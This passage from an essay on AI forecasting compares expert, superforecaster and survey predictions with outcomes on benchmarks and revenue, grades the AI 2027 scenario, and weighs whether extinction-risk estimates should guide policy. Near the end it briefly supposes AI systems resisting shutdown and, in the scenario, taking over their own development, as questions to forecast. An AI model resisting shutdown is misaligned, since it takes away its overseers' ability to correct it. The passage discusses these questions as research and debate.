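| Its score on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so the experts' advantage on the whole set is much smaller than the factor of about 65 it would be if the outcomes were independent.

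Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because experts did worse on green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The AI experts may therefore have done well partly because progress in their field sped up.

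Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they were about rare events or slowly changing quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule. This result gives some support to extrapolating AI trends over a year or two, but it is weak evidence for or against forecasts for 2027 that rely on the trend getting steeper.

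### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so his own forecasts were among those he checked in October 2026. The table shows some of his forecasts and typical ones from other people.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
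| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but actual progress was much faster still. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects steady two-point gains will soon guess too low.

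Todd's method favours his conclusion somewhat, because he scored many forecasts before their deadlines. A forecast for December 2026 can be proved wrong in April if it is too low, but not until December if it is too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Early scoring can't explain the FrontierMath result, because AI had already passed his 2026 forecast by the end of 2025.

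The choice of questions matters more. Most of the numbers concern AI's abilities in mathematics and programming and AI companies' revenue, which have all grown unusually fast. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. So "almost everyone underestimated AI" is fair for forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue, but not for forecasts of its effect on the economy.

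Todd's claim that company leaders were only a little too optimistic is harder to check than his assessment of the LEAP panel. The panel's forecasters gave numerical answers to fixed questions, while company leaders choose what to predict and often word their predictions vaguely.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an older Metaculus tournament, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The analysis covered the tournament's AI questions, which had offered cash prizes.

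### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The first ESPAI survey, in 2016, asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions in 2023 and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". AI had begun to write high-school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master the game *Angry Birds*.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can now do work of this kind, so AI seems to have reached both milestones ahead of the 2028 date. A third milestone with the same date, producing a song that listeners can't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, is harder to judge because the result depends on the listeners.

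The largest miss is in the December 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts seems to have posted only in September 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median was 28 years too late. The researchers' forecasts had looked about right in 2023, after seven years, but progress then sped up.

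Others did better, but few expected it this soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports LEAP's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

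### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked readers of its AI newsletter to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of it leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. They were far more worried than the average AI researcher, and most were early in their careers.

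| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
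| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents did well on benchmarks, but some had the advantage of answering after results from OpenAI's o3 model came out partway through the survey. The starting values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench include those results. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the results came out gave a median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024.

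Survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI puts the correct one at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also greatly overestimated how concerned the public would become about technology.

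Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI counts the weapons forecast as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance happen almost a third of the time, so this one is weak evidence that the forecast was too low.

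People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accurate benchmark forecasts are poor evidence for AGI by 2027, because someone can forecast scores well and still expect AGI to take decades if they doubt that high scores mean AI can do most real work.

Many forecasters are also overconfident. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked blog readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer to questions about AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them (Carlini, 2025). Readers were overconfident on every other question too.

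### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated numbers that can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, do this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They score each quantity by its "pace of progress", which is 1 if it grows as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it grows half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. A July note, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data, raises the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%.

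The individual measures behind the overall figure vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the authors had meant to predict, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their original graph, which contained an error.

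Averaging the results by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The forecasters used the category averages, which they thought were the better guide, although these were less flattering. But they graded their own predictions, and some of the grades depend on their own estimates.

Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is the clearest example. In February it was well behind the scenario, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) says this arguably made the grade too harsh. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the same speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Because the measure shifted so much in nine months, it is an unreliable basis for a grade, even though the scenario depends on it more than on anything else.

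At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Without this adjustment, a pace of 75% gives roughly summer 2027 to late 2028.

*AI 2027* was slightly too fast. By July 2026, fifteen months after its publication, events had moved at 75% of the pace it predicted and were about four months behind. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too slow by more than three years. The close match between *AI 2027* and events so far is good evidence that its authors understood the current trend. It is much weaker evidence for the later part of the story, in which AI takes over its own development, because that part has only begun to be tested.

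### Predictions that came too early

Some famous predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks prominent claims about AI, had graded five by September 2026, one of them as correct. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 also failed.

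Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* reports that he later said this had come true within Anthropic and some companies it works with, then clarified that he meant "many teams, not uniformly". Most people would have taken the original claim to cover the whole industry. That claim should have come true by September 2026 at the latest, according to Todd's rule that leaders' six-month promises take six to eighteen months.

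The site also marks as wrong Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a very similar passage in *AI 2027*, about AI that works more like an employee, as fairly accurate. They cited Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. The grade depends heavily on the grader when a prediction is unclear about how many agents or how much work would count.

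The site picks the loudest claims, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair measure of the industry's leaders. The State of AI Report has a longer record. Of the 69 forecasts it has made since 2018, 33 were correct, 13 were partly correct and 23 were wrong. Getting 48% fully correct would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for bold ones, and the report doesn't attach probabilities to its forecasts, so nobody can tell how good its record is.

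The next big test comes in early 2027. In a formal submission to the American government, Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive by then. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI.

### What a good record says about catastrophe

The one correct prediction on AI Forecast Ledger's list is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He had a bet with Paul Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Yudkowsky is also among the people most certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. The bet was about how fast AI would improve, so winning it doesn't show that he is right about whether people will control the result.

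The XPT data give little reason to trust either side more. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of several long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The test was not very sensitive, because it used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy.

Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative, since the experts did better on those and also gave higher estimates of risk. Superforecasters who gave low estimates because they expected slow progress should now raise them. But that expectation explained only a small part of their low estimates, since most of the gap between the two groups remained when both assumed AGI by 2070. Benchmark scores don't show what AI would do after reaching AGI or how people would respond.

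More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have assigned nine times as much probability to the actual outcome as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the result will only slightly favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% compared with the experts' 91%.

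### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to those who disagree, and that a forecaster's estimate is not a justification. They consider three ways to support such an estimate.

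The first is past experience. Car insurers have records of millions of similar drivers, so their estimates might differ by 20% depending on the data they use. Political forecasters have looser comparisons, such as earlier treaty withdrawals. Narayanan and Kapoor see no past event similar enough to extinction caused by AI to yield a probability. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a risk estimate based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably be tiny, but would apply only to today's AI.

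The second is a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no such theory of how AI will develop or how governments will react.

That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether someone is good at judging very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

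These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. A bigger error would take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. Researchers could run such a test, but people who are good at judging the risk of lightning or plane crashes may not be good at judging the risk from AI, so the lack of a close comparison remains the main problem.

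Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will be very powerful are more likely to study it, and because a high p(doom) signals commitment in some circles. They add that scoring rules heavily penalize a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that happens, so a person with a range of estimates has reason to report a high one. This last point is weak, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% should report the average, 0.37%. That is higher than the middle value, but it is the correct probability given those beliefs.

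Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions have to prove their case. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would make extinction more likely, which Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. Englander accepts their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high.

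Other defenders of the estimates say that governments can't avoid making one, because a government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small, and calling the risk "negligible" is just a vaguer estimate. This is right, but it doesn't show that the published numbers are any good. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many hunches just gives another one. Combining forecasts did make the XPT's short-term answers more accurate, but it works by cancelling out errors that differ from person to person, so an error that most of the forecasters share would remain.

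The remaining reply is that people can score forecasts of related events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI's abilities and economic effects, provided the questions are exact and measure something that matters. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave AI a 96% chance of matching people by 2040, but only because the question defined matching people as passing graduate exams. They thought that test was too easy to mean much for policy. Questions about whether AI resists shutdown, or whether governments act after an accident, would bear more directly on catastrophe. A forecaster who kept getting these questions wrong would deserve less trust on extinction, but even one with a good record might be wrong about a much more capable system.

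Policymakers also need to know how much a measure would change the risk. Another reader of the essay pointed out that this is easier for asteroids, because experts can estimate the danger if nobody acts. AI companies already work on making their products controllable, so it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. Conditional forecasts could help, but according to Alexander, nobody yet knows how well forecasting skill holds up on such questions.

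How much the uncertainty in these estimates matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million and can spend $100 billion on a measure that removes a tenth of the extinction risk. The measure is worth buying if the risk is above about 1 in 8,000. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both far above that, so the government doesn't need to know which is right. If halting AI development would remove the whole risk but cost $100 trillion, it would be worth it only if the risk were above 1.25%. The experts' estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong in this second case, because the decision depends on a difference that nobody can check. It is much weaker in the first, though to justify the measure the government would still have to reject estimates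 as low as the public's 1 in 30 million.
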